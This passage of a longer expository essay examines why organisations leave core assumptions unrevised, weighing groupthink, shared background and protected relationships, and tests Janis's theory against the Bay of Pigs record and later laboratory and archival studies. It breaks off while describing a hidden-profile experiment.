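# Why organisations fail to reconsider core assumptions: groupthink, shared experience and the protection of existing relationships

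## What core assumptions are and why they persist

A core assumption is a belief that a whole plan depends on but that the plan's own procedures do not test. Companies hold such beliefs about their customers, armies about the enemy, and donors about which charities do good. Researchers in organisation studies, social psychology and military planning have often described how people in organisations correct small errors quickly but leave core assumptions alone, sometimes when they already have evidence against them. The researchers disagree about the reason. One explanation is that members of a group feel pressure to agree. Another is that planners with the same training and history overlook the same things. A third is that changing the assumption would upset funders, partners and customers.

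*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, 2002), a book about a method that the research institute RAND developed for the US Army, gives an everyday example. Someone plans a romantic dinner for Friday on the patio of a seafood restaurant. The goal is a good evening together, and the plan is to invite the guest, book the table and check that there is petrol in the car. The planner can also follow the forecast through the week and move the table indoors if rain looks likely. The plan assumes that the guest eats seafood, but this assumption is not on the list of steps, and none of the steps will show whether it is true. The planner can complete every step correctly and still find at dinner that the guest is allergic to seafood. One question at the time of the invitation would have settled the matter, so almost all of the difficulty is in noticing the need to ask.

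*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), an earlier report on the method, defines an assumption as important if its negation would force significant changes in the plan. One assumption in a draft of future US Army doctrine was that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. The Army had spent a great deal of money preparing for this, but the assumption did not meet the definition, because operations would go ahead unchanged if the Army fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would work well enough to matter in battle did meet it. The RAND team and the doctrine's writers agreed on a list of 23 assumptions, 15 of them explicit in the documents and eight implicit. The report prints nine of these as a sample, of which the team judged only the implicit ones to be arguably important.

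A core assumption can be true under either definition, and many are. Dewar thinks success is one reason people stop noticing them: a plan works, the beliefs behind it become part of standard procedure, and after some years nobody can challenge them because everybody accepts them.

### Single-loop and double-loop learning

The usual terms for this come from Chris Argyris. In *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems* (1982), he describes a thermostat set to 68 degrees, which turns the heat on when the room cools and off when it warms but never changes the setting. He calls this single-loop learning, which means correcting actions without revising the assumption behind them. Double-loop learning means revising the assumption itself, in this case by reconsidering whether 68 degrees is the right temperature. Budgets, audits and quality checks are nearly all single-loop devices,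 because they exist to carry out a policy that somebody has already settled.

According to Argyris, staff will probably correct an overspent budget if they can do so without questioning the objectives behind it or anyone's competence or loyalty. If a person or department could get into trouble, the error becomes harder to correct and even to identify. Subordinates may withhold or doctor information. Their superiors respond with tighter controls, which make the subordinates even more fearful.

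Argyris's main example is a large newspaper whose top managers he was advising. The managers treated one another as rivals, and most of them believed that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce the conflict. Argyris doubted this but helped them get the system. A year later, some errors had gone, but the more difficult ones remained, hidden in the new financial system. The managers who had most loudly refused to discuss the rivalry now admitted that it had become less likely that anyone would deal with it.

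This is one case, told by a consultant whose prediction came true. Argyris also asserts that every organisation he and Donald Schön had studied fitted his model of suppressed double-loop learning. If so, the model cannot explain why some organisations revise their assumptions and others in a similar position do not. Explaining that difference requires causes that vary between organisations.

### Where the doubt is

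Pressure to agree is the best known of the proposed causes, mostly as groupthink, the psychologist Irving Janis's term for poor group decisions that come from members' wish to agree. On this account, someone in the group has doubts but keeps quiet, or voices them once and gives way.

If shared experience is why an organisation fails to reconsider an assumption, nobody in the group doubts it. The members say what they think, and they agree because they studied the same subjects, worked in the same places and learned from the same successes. Even a secret ballot would be unanimous, because the people with doubts are outside the group.

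An assumption may be widely doubted inside an organisation, yet people leave it alone because acting on the doubt could damage a relationship they want to protect. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman (1989), in *Mimetic Processes Within an Interorganizational Field*, draw on the sociologist Mark Granovetter for the point that managers will accept a worse deal in the short run to keep a long-term relationship with a buyer or seller they trust. That is often sensible, since trusted partners are less likely to cheat. But when the relationship depends on an assumption, managers protect the assumption too. Active inertia, the management scholar Donald Sull's term for answering change by doing more of what worked before, partly describes this behaviour.

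The right remedy depends on the cause. Anonymous voting might bring out doubts that members are holding back, but it would not help a group whose members have none. Outsiders might raise doubts in such a group, but they would change little where insiders already know about the problem and have too much to lose by acting on it. In a real organisation, the causes can also overlap and be hard to tell apart. A junior analyst who says nothing in front of the director may be yielding to the group or protecting a career, and the minutes of the meeting will look the same in either case.

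### How people come to share assumptions

Homophily is the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed several decades of research and found it in marriage, friendship, advice at work and appearing together in public. In one American national sample, people's circles of confidants had about half the educational diversity of the population. Only 8% of adults with at least two confidants named someone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would produce. *Social networks are more demographically diverse than in the past* (LSE USAPP, 2014), an account of later research, reports more ties across race and religion but attributes the whole increase to changes in the population.

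McPherson and colleagues distinguish two sources of likeness. Baseline homophily is the likeness that comes from the pool of people available. A firm that recruits from three engineering schools will employ engineers from those schools even if its managers have no preference for them. Inbreeding homophily is any likeness beyond that, whether it comes from personal preference or from smaller settings, such as clubs and committees, that sort people further. An organisation can therefore become uniform without anyone intending it.

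The review also describes studies that followed teenagers over time and found that friends behaved alike more because they had chosen similar friends than because they had influenced one another. The reviewers believe that the same holds for attitudes. If it also holds in organisations, much of the agreement seen in a meeting existed before the meeting began, and looking for pressure in the meeting will not explain it. The review also found that people overestimate how much their friends agree with them because friends tend to leave disagreements undiscussed, so some apparent consensus is disagreement that nobody has voiced.

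In *The People Make the Place*, the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider (1987) proposed that organisations form through a cycle of attraction, selection and attrition. People apply to places that seem to suit them, recruiters choose applicants who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. After enough rounds, the staff resemble one another, and the organisation's habits are largely theirs.

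The evidence for the cycle is uneven. Bretz, Ash and Dreher (1989), in *Do People Make the Place?*, gave participants job offers from two organisations and recorded which they accepted. Participants who chose different organisations differed in their need for achievement but in none of the other needs the researchers measured, which is weak support for the attraction step. The evidence for attrition is stronger. McPherson and colleagues cite a study of voluntary groups in which the members least like the rest were the most likely to leave. But people of the same age and education need not share an opinion about the future of an industry, so someone who blames shared background for a bad plan still has to show that the assumption came from that background.

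Funding can select for beliefs directly. A funding belief is a belief, shared by a funder and those it funds, about what deserves money. Suppose a foundation believes in one approach to a problem and pays for projects that take it. The project leaders hire people who want to work on that approach, while people who think it mistaken apply elsewhere or cannot make a living in the field. Some years later, the foundation asks the field's experts whether the approach is sound. Most of the experts it can find have careers that depend on the answer being yes, though each may answer sincerely.

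Galaskiewicz and Wasserman tested one link in that chain of reasoning. They examined the donations of 75 companies to 198 nonprofit organisations in Minneapolis-St. Paul in 1980 and 1984. A company was likely to give more to nonprofits already funded by firms whose chief executives or giving officers its own people knew personally, and to nonprofits that the local philanthropic elite regarded well. Earlier work by Galaskiewicz had found that giving officers who were in direct contact tended to admire the same nonprofits. Galaskiewicz and Wasserman argue that corporate donors rely on people they trust because they do not use the service they pay for and learn very late, if at all, whether the gift did any good. An acquaintance's recommendation may be good information, but it becomes a problem when people assume that a nonprofit with five donors has been assessed independently five times.

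Applicants adapt as well. Stanford GSB's *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity* describes how the sociologist Walter Powell used to see colourfully dressed students hurry into the bathrooms before job interviews and come out in muted business clothes. Someone who writes a grant proposal to suit the funder does much the same. The belief they appear to share with the funder is partly for show, and they have good reason to keep their doubts private.

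### What ten similar advisers are worth

A short calculation gives a sense of how much likeness can cost. Ten advisers each estimate some quantity, for instance next year's demand for a product, and the organisation averages their answers. Let every adviser's error have the same variance, s², and let the errors of any two advisers correlate at r. The variance of the average of n such estimates is s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent advisers it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent advisers to which the group is equivalent:

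m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With ten advisers and a correlation of 0.6, m = 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10/6.4, or about 1.6. If a single adviser typically misses by 100 units, the average of these ten would miss by 80, compared with about 32 if they were independent.

Adding more advisers of the same kind barely helps, because averaging removes only the errors they don't share. A hundred of them are equivalent to 1.66 independent advisers, and no number of them can exceed 1/r, here 1.67, where r is the correlation between their errors. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that, in general, a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each added source can fall very quickly.

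Adding one equally skilled outsider, whose errors are unrelated to those of the ten insiders, raises the total from about 1.6 to about 2.6. Adding ninety more insiders instead would raise it by less than 0.1. To get the full gain from the outsider, the organisation must give that person 39% of the weight in the decision. If it weights all eleven people equally, the total reaches only about 1.9.

The formula assumes that all the advisers are equally good, that every pair is equally correlated, and that their errors don't consistently lean in one direction. The last condition matters most for core assumptions. If all ten advisers always err in the same direction because they share a false belief, the formula overstates their worth. The figure of 0.6 is only an illustration, and most organisations have never measured the correlation. The formula also covers only estimates of a quantity, so it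 leaves out the contribution of an adviser who points out that the group is estimating the wrong quantity, though that may be the adviser the group needs.

### The trouble with famous failures

Most of what people know about failed assumptions comes from cases that ended badly. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers who meet in 1940 to imagine how a war might begin. One suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea. The scene is striking because Japan attacked Pearl Harbor the following year. People rarely retell the suggestions that such groups were right to dismiss, though there must have been many more of them. Suppose a hundred organisations each ignore a warning about a core assumption, and the warning turns out to be right in five cases. Inquiries will look into those five. Someone who read all five reports would find an ignored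 warning in each and might conclude that ignoring warnings leads to disaster, when it did so in only five of the hundred cases.

Members of an inquiry also write with hindsight, so they can pick out the one memo that contained the right warning. The planners, if they read it at all, read it among hundreds of others. Dewar and colleagues admit that people often recognise implicit assumptions only in retrospect.

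Keeping an assumption is often right. In 1987 Dewar's team pointed out that proposed Army doctrine rested on an unstated assumption that the United States would keep its lead in long-range weapons. The Army changed the doctrine to address this, and the lead held. In late 2000 the team told a manufacturer's head of planning that the company's plans seemed to assume an endless boom. He was taken aback and agreed to consider a downturn, but the market turned before the company had finished. Neither group of planners had noticed its assumption, and the outcomes differed because of outside events. Dewar concedes that it is difficult to measure how many surprises his method has prevented. Questioning assumptions also takes time, and people who reopened every one would have little left for anything else.

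Laboratory experiments avoid part of this problem, because the experimenter fixes the right answer in advance and can run many groups, successes included. They pay for it with participants who are mostly strangers to one another and have little to lose. For historical cases the best protection is to ask the same questions of each, and to ask them about what people knew at the time:

- What did the organisation assume, and could any of its own procedures have shown the assumption to be wrong?
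- Who doubted it, and did they belong to the group that made the plan?
- Where did the doubt go? Did it reach anyone who had both the authority to act and a duty to answer?
- Who would have lost money, standing or a partner if the organisation had acted on the doubt?
- What finally changed the assumption, or failed to: an argument, new people, an outside order, or the disaster itself?
- Would a sensible person without knowledge of the outcome have kept the assumption anyway?

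## The Bay of Pigs and the theory of groupthink

On 17 April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs, on the south coast of Cuba, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had recruited and trained them, and President John F. Kennedy had approved the landing after nearly three months of meetings with his senior advisers. Castro's forces defeated the exiles within three days. Irving Janis began his work on groupthink by asking how such able people could have agreed to the plan, and the Bay of Pigs has been the standard illustration of his theory ever since. Many of the memoranda that participants wrote before the landing are now public, so his account can be compared with them.

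### How the landing won approval

*Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs* (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), a Harvard teaching case, describes a plan that grew in stages. In March 1960 President Dwight Eisenhower approved a programme to send small teams of exiles into Cuba to train and lead a resistance. By the autumn Richard Bissell, the CIA official in charge, had concluded that Cuba had no organised underground for the teams to join. In November he moved most of the recruits to conventional military training so that they could land as a single force. He thought this was a minor, internal change and did not consult the president at the time.

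The change was larger than he thought. The CIA had first meant to strengthen a resistance inside Cuba, but it now expected a landing to set off a resistance it had been unable to find. According to *Memorandum for the Record* (1961), an inquiry under General Maxwell Taylor later told Kennedy that after March 1960 the government had never formally reviewed whether a paramilitary operation was necessary.

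After Kennedy took office on 20 January 1961, the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, reviewed the invasion plan for him. The officers who studied it, under General David Gray, were rather pessimistic. The Chiefs softened this judgement in their report of 3 February, which gave the plan "a fair chance of ultimate success". Gray said later that his committee had expected readers to take "a fair chance" as "not too good". Under Eisenhower, the Chiefs had grown used to briefing on other agencies' operations without volunteering opinions. Kennedy's staff did not know this and read the report as an endorsement.

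On 11 March Kennedy turned down the CIA's chosen site, the town of Trinidad, because a landing there would look too much like an American invasion. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, an official digest of government records, the CIA took four days to produce a new plan for the Bay of Pigs, a thinly populated swamp about 100 miles to the west. The Chiefs called the new site feasible but still preferred Trinidad, which the senior civilians seem to have overlooked. Kennedy approved the new plan in mid-March, kept the right to cancel it up to 24 hours before the landing, and gave his final approval on 16 April.

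### Secrecy, a rising and the mountains

Kennedy and his advisers assumed that the United States could hide its part in the landing. In January the *New York Times* had described the exiles' training camp in Guatemala, and *Time* magazine had reported that the CIA was paying for their political organisation. Three officers whom the Joint Chiefs sent to the camp in February put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15, and said the landing would fail without surprise. The Chiefs nevertheless gave Kennedy a fairly optimistic report. Castro's agents had by then described the camp and its aircraft in a detailed report (National Security Archive, 2026).

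The planners also assumed that many Cubans would rise against Castro. When Kennedy pressed Bissell about this on 29 March, Bissell said that the exiles could count on the active support of a quarter of the population. The CIA's own analysts had repeatedly reported that Castro was very popular. After the defeat, the agency's inspector general, Lyman Kirkpatrick, investigated for almost six months and found "no intelligence evidence" that Cubans would join the invaders in significant numbers. Bissell's office disputed his conclusions. No uprising took place. The planners had not told the Cuban underground the date of the landing, and the police rounded up suspected opponents, including 200,000 people in Havana alone.

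Finally, the planners assumed that the exiles could escape if the landing failed. At Trinidad they could have slipped into the Escambray Mountains and joined the guerrillas. The Bay of Pigs was eighty miles from those mountains and surrounded by swamp. Bates and Rosenbloom write that nobody pointed this out to Kennedy. According to the State Department, however, he asked on 29 March whether a beaten force could still disperse as guerrillas, and Bissell replied that the CIA would have to withdraw all of it. Yet on 8 April Kennedy told an aide that the men could "melt into the mountains", and in the week before the landing Bissell assured the president's brother Robert, the attorney general, that they could become guerrillas. Taylor's inquiry concluded that this belief had greatly influenced the approval of the plan. If the State Department's account is right, Kennedy heard the correct answer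 and returned to the old assumption within ten days, so his mistake is hard to attribute to anyone's silence.

Some participants instead blamed the defeat on Kennedy's decision on 16 April to cancel a second air strike on Castro's airfields. He cancelled it because the cover story for the first strike had been discredited at the United Nations. Colonel Jack Hawkins, the operation's paramilitary chief, wrote in May that the cancellation had doomed the landing. With better air cover the exiles might well have held the beach for longer. But 1,400 men would still have needed a popular uprising to bring down the government, and Hawkins himself concluded that only the open use of American force could remove Castro.

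### What became of the doubts

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian who had just joined the White House staff, objected twice in writing. He warned in February, in *Memorandum From the Presidentʼs Special Assistant (Schlesinger) to President Kennedy*, that the world would blame the United States for any attack, however it was disguised. He also conceded that the attack might have to go ahead, and suggested first luring Castro into a raid on Haiti, to cloud the moral issue.

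Schlesinger's memorandum of 5 April 1961 is more direct but still hedged. He was against the landing "on balance" and thought its risks slightly greater than those of abandoning it. He called the evidence for a rising inconclusive and preferred to go on slipping exiles into Cuba. Kennedy replied only that he could still stop the operation and would have to see. By 10 April Schlesinger was advising Kennedy on how to limit the political damage. The next day Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger that the president had made up his mind and asked him not to push his objections further.

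Senator William Fulbright, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, learned of the plan from the newspapers. On 30 March he gave Kennedy a long memorandum, in which he argued that the invasion was illegal and immoral, that the American role would become public, and that the exiles might meet resistance they could not overcome. Kennedy invited him to repeat this at a meeting on 4 April. When Fulbright had finished, Kennedy began asking his advisers for a yes or no on the plan, without opening a discussion of what Fulbright had said.

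Accounts of that poll differ. Bates and Rosenbloom report that nobody voted no, though several of those present later claimed to have had serious doubts. But General Gray's notes of the meeting say that Secretary of State Dean Rusk opposed the plan. Gray wrote them on 9 May, after the defeat, so they are not conclusive. They are consistent with the official digest, which says that Rusk had argued in February for delaying any action and seeking the support of other countries in the Americas.

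Rusk's deputy, Chester Bowles, had learned of the plan only in late March, when he stood in for Rusk at a meeting. Bowles (1961), in *Memorandum From the Under Secretary of State (Bowles)*, told Rusk he found the proposal "profoundly disturbing". He asked to see the president if Rusk would not stop it. Rusk later told him the operation would not amount to anything.

Most of the doubters had spoken up or written to someone with the power to act. Fulbright and Schlesinger reached the president himself, who read their memoranda but was not obliged to answer either of them. Their most developed arguments concerned America's reputation and the law, and Schlesinger later admitted that such arguments stood little chance against assurances from the CIA and the Defense Department that the landing would work.

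### Janis's model

In his 1971 article *Groupthink*, Janis distinguished the wish to agree from ordinary fear of speaking out. He argued that members who feel accepted by a group have less to fear from disagreeing with it, but that they also adopt its norms, want to avoid disunity, and come to believe that whatever the leader or the majority proposes is sound. In his account, members mostly suppress doubts without intending to, and they do so more as the group's cohesion, meaning how strongly members value belonging, increases.

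Janis later extended the model, and Aldag and Fuller (1993), in *Beyond Fiasco*, set out the full version as a causal sequence:

1. **Antecedent conditions.** Moderate to high cohesion is necessary but not sufficient. Groupthink becomes more likely if the group also has structural faults: isolation from outsiders, a leader who is not impartial, no methodical procedure for decisions, and members of similar background and ideology. A stressful situation adds to the risk, especially when members see little hope of a better solution than the leader's, or when recent failures, a very hard task or a moral dilemma have lowered their confidence.
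2. **Concurrence-seeking.** Under these conditions members strive for agreement.
3. **Eight symptoms.** The striving shows in the beliefs and behaviour listed in the table below.
4. **Seven defects of decision.** The group surveys too few alternatives and too few objectives. It does not re-examine the course it prefers or the ones it has rejected. It searches poorly for information, favours what supports its choice, and makes no plans for setbacks. A good outcome becomes unlikely.

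Similarity of background is thus already part of Janis's theory, but only as one of several conditions that make pressure to agree more likely.

| Symptom | Janis's evidence from the Bay of Pigs |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | The advisers went on believing in secrecy after news of the plan had leaked. |
| Collective rationalisation | None in the 1971 article, where the examples come from Vietnam and Pearl Harbor. |
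| Belief in the group's own morality | The group did not discuss the moral objections of Schlesinger and Fulbright. |
| Stereotypes of the enemy | The advisers thought Castro's air force and army weak, and Castro not clever enough to put down a rising. |
| Pressure on dissenters | Kennedy let the CIA's representatives rebut each doubt at once, and did not call on Schlesinger in the poll. |
| Self-censorship | Schlesinger objected on paper but raised only "a few timid questions" in the meetings. |
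| Illusion of unanimity | Members took silence for agreement, though Kennedy, Rusk and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had widely differing assumptions about the plan. |
| Mindguards, members who shield the group from unwelcome information | Robert Kennedy told Schlesinger to stop. Rusk did not pass on objections from Bowles and two other officials. |

The antecedent conditions fit the case unevenly. Secrecy isolated the group. Rusk's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, was outside it and was one of the two other officials whose objections Rusk kept back. Procedure was weak because Kennedy was dismantling Eisenhower's system of boards and committees. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, as Janis acknowledged, but he let the plan's sponsors dominate the discussion. The group was also under time pressure because Guatemala wanted the exiles gone by the end of April, the rainy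 season was coming, and Castro would soon have Soviet jets. There is little sign, however, of low confidence from recent failures, since Schlesinger called the administration's mood euphoric.

The group also showed several of the defects the theory predicts. After the landing site changed, it did not reassess what would happen to the force if it were beaten. On 27 January the Joint Chiefs had complained that the CIA had no detailed plans in case its scheme proved inadequate. But Kennedy did look for alternatives, and as late as 4 April he was still asking for an operation that would infiltrate units of 200 to 250 men.

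The silences are a more serious problem for Janis's theory. Schlesinger thought that pressing his objections would only give him a reputation as a nuisance. Bates and Rosenbloom suggest that Rusk may have feared looking soft, because the White House thought his department stuffy. If so, both men knowingly held back to protect their standing among people they had worked with for a few months. Janis described members who lose sight of their doubts because they have adopted the group's norms, but Schlesinger remained aware of his doubts throughout.

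Janis contrasted the Bay of Pigs with the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when Kennedy and essentially the same advisers had to respond to Soviet nuclear missiles on the island. By then Kennedy had changed the way they worked. Janis drew nine recommendations from this case and the Marshall Plan, the American programme of aid to post-war Europe. Among other things, he advised that leaders not state a preference at the start and that every member act as a critic. He also advised groups to consult outside experts, split up from time to time under different chairmen, hold a second-chance meeting before the final choice, and appoint a devil's advocate.

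If the membership was much the same, cohesion was probably no lower in 1962, so the improvement must have come from something else. Janis credited the new procedures. But the advisers also knew by then how the Bay of Pigs had ended, so the two cases differ in more than procedure. The psychologist Clark McCauley later argued that the missile crisis involved two decisions. He classed the first, a very quick agreement on a tough military response, as groupthink. In the second, the group chose carefully between forms of that response and settled on a naval blockade.

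### Kramer's political reading

In 1998 Roderick Kramer, a specialist in organisational behaviour at Stanford, re-examined the Bay of Pigs decision using declassified documents, oral histories and memoirs that had not been available to Janis. He concluded that Janis had overstated the role of small-group dynamics. He argued that Kennedy weighed the options mainly by their political consequences and wanted above all to avoid losses that would damage his reputation. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, the introduction to the journal issue that carried Kramer's article, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) place him among those who would reformulate the theory. They take him to mean that the wish to keep political power can itself produce groupthink in government.

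Much in the record supports Kramer. On 11 March the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, told Kennedy that there was a "disposal problem", because if the CIA brought the exiles back to the United States, they would tell everyone what they had been doing. Dulles also asked whether Kennedy was going to be less anti-Communist than Eisenhower. According to the State Department's digest, Kennedy feared that people would accuse him of wasting perhaps the last good chance to save Cuba from Communism. He changed the landing site and cancelled the air strike for political reasons, and both decisions made military success less likely.

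So cancelling was certain to hurt Kennedy himself, and immediately. This brings the case close to the third explanation for unrevised assumptions, the protection of standing and relationships. But a president who cared about his reputation also had good reason to find out whether Cubans would rise, because a public defeat would hurt him more than a quiet cancellation. Political calculation explains much better why he found the plan hard to stop than why he believed that Cubans would rise and that the invaders could escape to the mountains.

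He believed in them largely because the CIA told him to. Kirkpatrick concluded that CIA officials had misled the White House about the chances of success. People who accept a plan because its sponsors gave them false assurances are not necessarily yielding to their group. Janis granted that faulty intelligence deserved much of the blame, but he argued that none of the advisers had even questioned the planners' view that Castro was weak. The documents do not fully support this. On 3 February the Joint Chiefs wrote that success depended on local support and that the government should keep evaluating that support until the decision to launch. Two months later Schlesinger called the evidence for an uprising inconclusive. Despite these doubts, nobody made the CIA prove the assumption.

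### Laboratory tests of the theory

A single case can fit several theories, so tests with many groups are important, but there have been surprisingly few. Turner and Pratkanis counted fewer than two dozen empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, reviewed 11 laboratory studies, nearly all of which used different tasks. Most participants were students, and none were policymakers.

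Matie Flowers ran the first experiment in 1977, and it set the pattern for later ones. She formed teams of undergraduates, some of friends and some of strangers, and asked them to decide what a school should do about an ageing teacher who could no longer keep order. She trained some leaders to invite ideas and others to press for their own solution and for unanimity. Teams with open leaders proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts. Whether the members were friends made no difference.

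In 1978 John Courtright told some groups of first-year students that he had chosen them to be compatible, and others that they would probably not like each other. All the groups discussed how the University of Iowa should recruit students. He told some that argument was the best way to solve a problem, and others that they had little time and must cooperate. The cohesive groups told to cooperate disagreed least, as Janis would expect. Courtright found no other significant effects, even on the quality of the decisions.

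In a 1985 study by Carrie Leana, students had to rank six employees for dismissal. Groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, though their members privately agreed with it less. Contrary to Janis's theory, members of less cohesive groups held back more information. In 1986 Gregory Moorhead and Ray Montanari likewise found less self-censorship and more alternatives in cohesive teams playing a business game. Reviewers disagree about what that study found on dissent, as Esser reports that cohesion reduced it and Aldag and Fuller report that cohesion increased it.

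Janis called cohesion necessary but not sufficient for groupthink, so he might answer that the proper test is whether it does harm in combination with a directive leader or poor procedures. Flowers tested the combination with leadership and found no such effect. In 1984, Michael Callaway and Esser found an effect for cohesion combined with procedures, but only after their planned analysis had failed and they had regrouped participants by how cohesive the participants said their groups were. In those results, highly cohesive groups without a decision procedure disagreed least and made the worst decisions.

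The best laboratory evidence for Janis comes from Marlene Turner, Anthony Pratkanis and two colleagues in 1992. To make some groups cohesive, they gave them labels and had the members discuss what they had in common. They also threatened some groups by telling them that trainers would show a video of their discussion in classes if they did badly. Cohesive groups under threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither cohesion nor threat, which the theory does not predict. In a further experiment, cohesive groups under threat did better when the researchers gave them an excuse for possible failure, perhaps because the members had less need to protect the group's image.

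In 1994 Brian Mullen and colleagues combined the results of nine laboratory studies and found no overall relation between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found signs that cohesion harmed decisions in large groups when it came from personal liking, but no such signs when it came from commitment to the task.

Studies have given much more support to the role of leadership. In four of the laboratory studies, groups with directive or power-seeking leaders shared fewer facts, considered fewer solutions, or both. Three studies also linked poor decision procedures to less disagreement or worse decisions; in one, a unanimity rule produced worse decisions than majority rule. Aldag and Fuller are not impressed by the leadership results, because a leader who presses for one solution and discourages the exploration of others will, almost by definition, get a group that considers few alternatives.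 The finding is probably true and useful to anyone who chairs meetings, but it gives little support to the rest of the theory's causal chain.

### Tests on historical decisions

Archival studies avoid the main weakness of laboratory studies because they examine real groups with much at stake. In 1989 McCauley checked Janis's descriptions of eight decisions for the antecedent conditions. All eight groups were cohesive and under external threat, so neither condition could be used to distinguish good decisions from bad. Of the six conditions that varied, the six groupthink decisions had 21 out of a possible 36, and the two sound decisions had 5 out of 12. Without the Watergate cover-up, which had all six conditions, the groupthink decisions had exactly half. McCauley thought the best predictors were isolation, a leader who promotes his own view, and similarity among members. He also classed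 the Bay of Pigs as a case involving compliance, meaning public agreement without private conviction, which fits Schlesinger's silence better than Janis's account does.

McCauley's result does not show that cohesion is unnecessary, because none of the groups he examined lacked it. Bertram Raven believed he had found a group without cohesion in 1974. He studied relations among 12 of President Nixon's men during Watergate and found little mutual liking, only loyalty to Nixon and a strong wish to belong. Janis replied that the group that made the decisions had five members, who were on good terms at the time. He may have been right, but his theory is hard to test if he can redefine the group after seeing the result.

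The largest archival test came from Philip Tetlock and colleagues in 1992. They studied ten decisions using a Q sort, in which coders ranked a fixed set of statements by how well each described the group from the point of view of historians who had written about the decision. They then compared each ranking with an ideal pattern of groupthink and ideal patterns of careful decision-making. The results agreed with Janis's classification of all seven of his main cases. Their statistical model of the causes showed a strong link from structural and procedural faults to the striving for agreement, and from there to the symptoms and the defects. It did not support cohesion or a stressful situation as causes.

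This is the best evidence for the middle of Janis's chain, but it relies on historians' accounts, and historians who know that a decision failed may describe the meetings as worse than they were. Aldag and Fuller cite an experiment by Richard Guzzo and colleagues in which people who learned of a bad outcome inferred a bad process. The same doubt applies to a 1987 study that Janis published with Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, which scored 19 international crises and found that decisions with more of the predicted defects had worse results. That finding also concerns only the last step of the theory, from defects to bad results, since careless work can have many causes besides a wish to agree.

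### Verdicts and replies

Won-Woo Park reviewed the research in 1990 and found that most studies supported the theory only in part. Each had tested only some of the conditions against some of the consequences. He also noted that most of the symptoms are private beliefs, which outsiders cannot easily observe, so researchers should ask the members. Questionnaires have not solved the problem. One commercial index has five questions for each symptom, but Esser reports that agreement among the questions in each set ranged from 0.02 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

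Park then ran the fuller test he had called for and published it in 2000. According to Aldag (2022), in an article also titled *Groupthink*, participants played roles in a decision scenario while Park tested 23 of the theory's predictions. The results supported two predictions, were statistically significant in the opposite direction for seven, and showed no significant effect for the other 14. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result in 23 tests, so the two successes are weak evidence for the theory, while the seven reversals are hard to dismiss. Park described Janis's predictions as only partially correct, which Aldag considers far too generous.

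In 1998, Esser thought it was too early to accept or discard the theory. He argued that experimenters may have created the wrong kind of cohesion, since students who are told they are compatible do not necessarily see themselves as a group. He added that groupthink could be a syndrome, which a doctor recognises from the overall pattern even when some symptoms are missing. Aldag and Fuller, though more sceptical, agree that the laboratory studies seldom recreated the conditions Janis had in mind.

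The point about cohesion is fair, but it is only a partial defence of the theory, because cohesion also failed to predict groupthink in the archival studies of presidents and their closest advisers. Treating groupthink as a syndrome also makes the theory harder to test. Turner and Pratkanis distinguish three readings: a strict one, on which groupthink needs all the antecedent conditions, an additive one, on which it grows with their number, and a liberal one, on which the effects depend on the particular mixture. Only the liberal reading is consistent with the evidence, and hardly any result could count against it. Janis himself rejected such a loose reading, writing in 1989 that an analyst must find practically all the symptoms, together with the antecedent conditions and the expected defects.

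### What the word can still explain

Very few decisions qualify as groupthink by Janis's standard, and most people who use the word mean only that a group cared too much about agreement. Aldag accepts that use but notes that the idea is older than Janis. In the early 1930s Richard Schanck wrote about groups in which each doubter stays silent because he believes he is the only one, and in the 1950s Solomon Asch's experiments showed people yielding to a majority that was plainly wrong. In this looser sense, the word describes part of what happened in the Bay of Pigs decision. Schlesinger had doubts and recorded them before the landing, but he kept largely quiet in the meetings, which he attributed to the circumstances of the discussion. An analyst who finds such evidence from before the outcome has grounds to say there was pressure to agree.

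Groupthink describes other parts of the case badly. Bissell's confidence in an uprising came from inside the CIA and existed before Kennedy's advisers met. Kennedy returned to the idea of the mountains after a direct question had been asked and, if the official digest is right, answered correctly. Calling these groupthink too would only repeat that the decision was bad.

Researchers have disagreed about whether groupthink was behind the failed American attempt to rescue hostages from Iran in 1980. Steve Smith examined the decision in 1984 and reported all eight symptoms of groupthink, but Tetlock and colleagues assessed it in 1992 and found that it did not fit the groupthink pattern.

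## Hidden-profile experiments: why groups discuss what everyone already knows

The US government had many of the facts that counted against the Bay of Pigs landing, but different people held them. Psychologists call a decision a hidden profile if a group can identify the best option only by pooling facts that each member holds alone. They have created such decisions in laboratories since the 1980s, and most groups they tested chose a worse option. The experiments let researchers test whether a group can go wrong when nobody feels pressure to agree.

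### Choosing a student president

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students at Miami University to choose a student body president from three imaginary candidates. The researchers wrote 16 facts about each candidate, such as hobbies, grades and views on dormitory visiting hours. Other students had rated the facts beforehand. By those ratings, Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral ones and four bad ones, while B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad.

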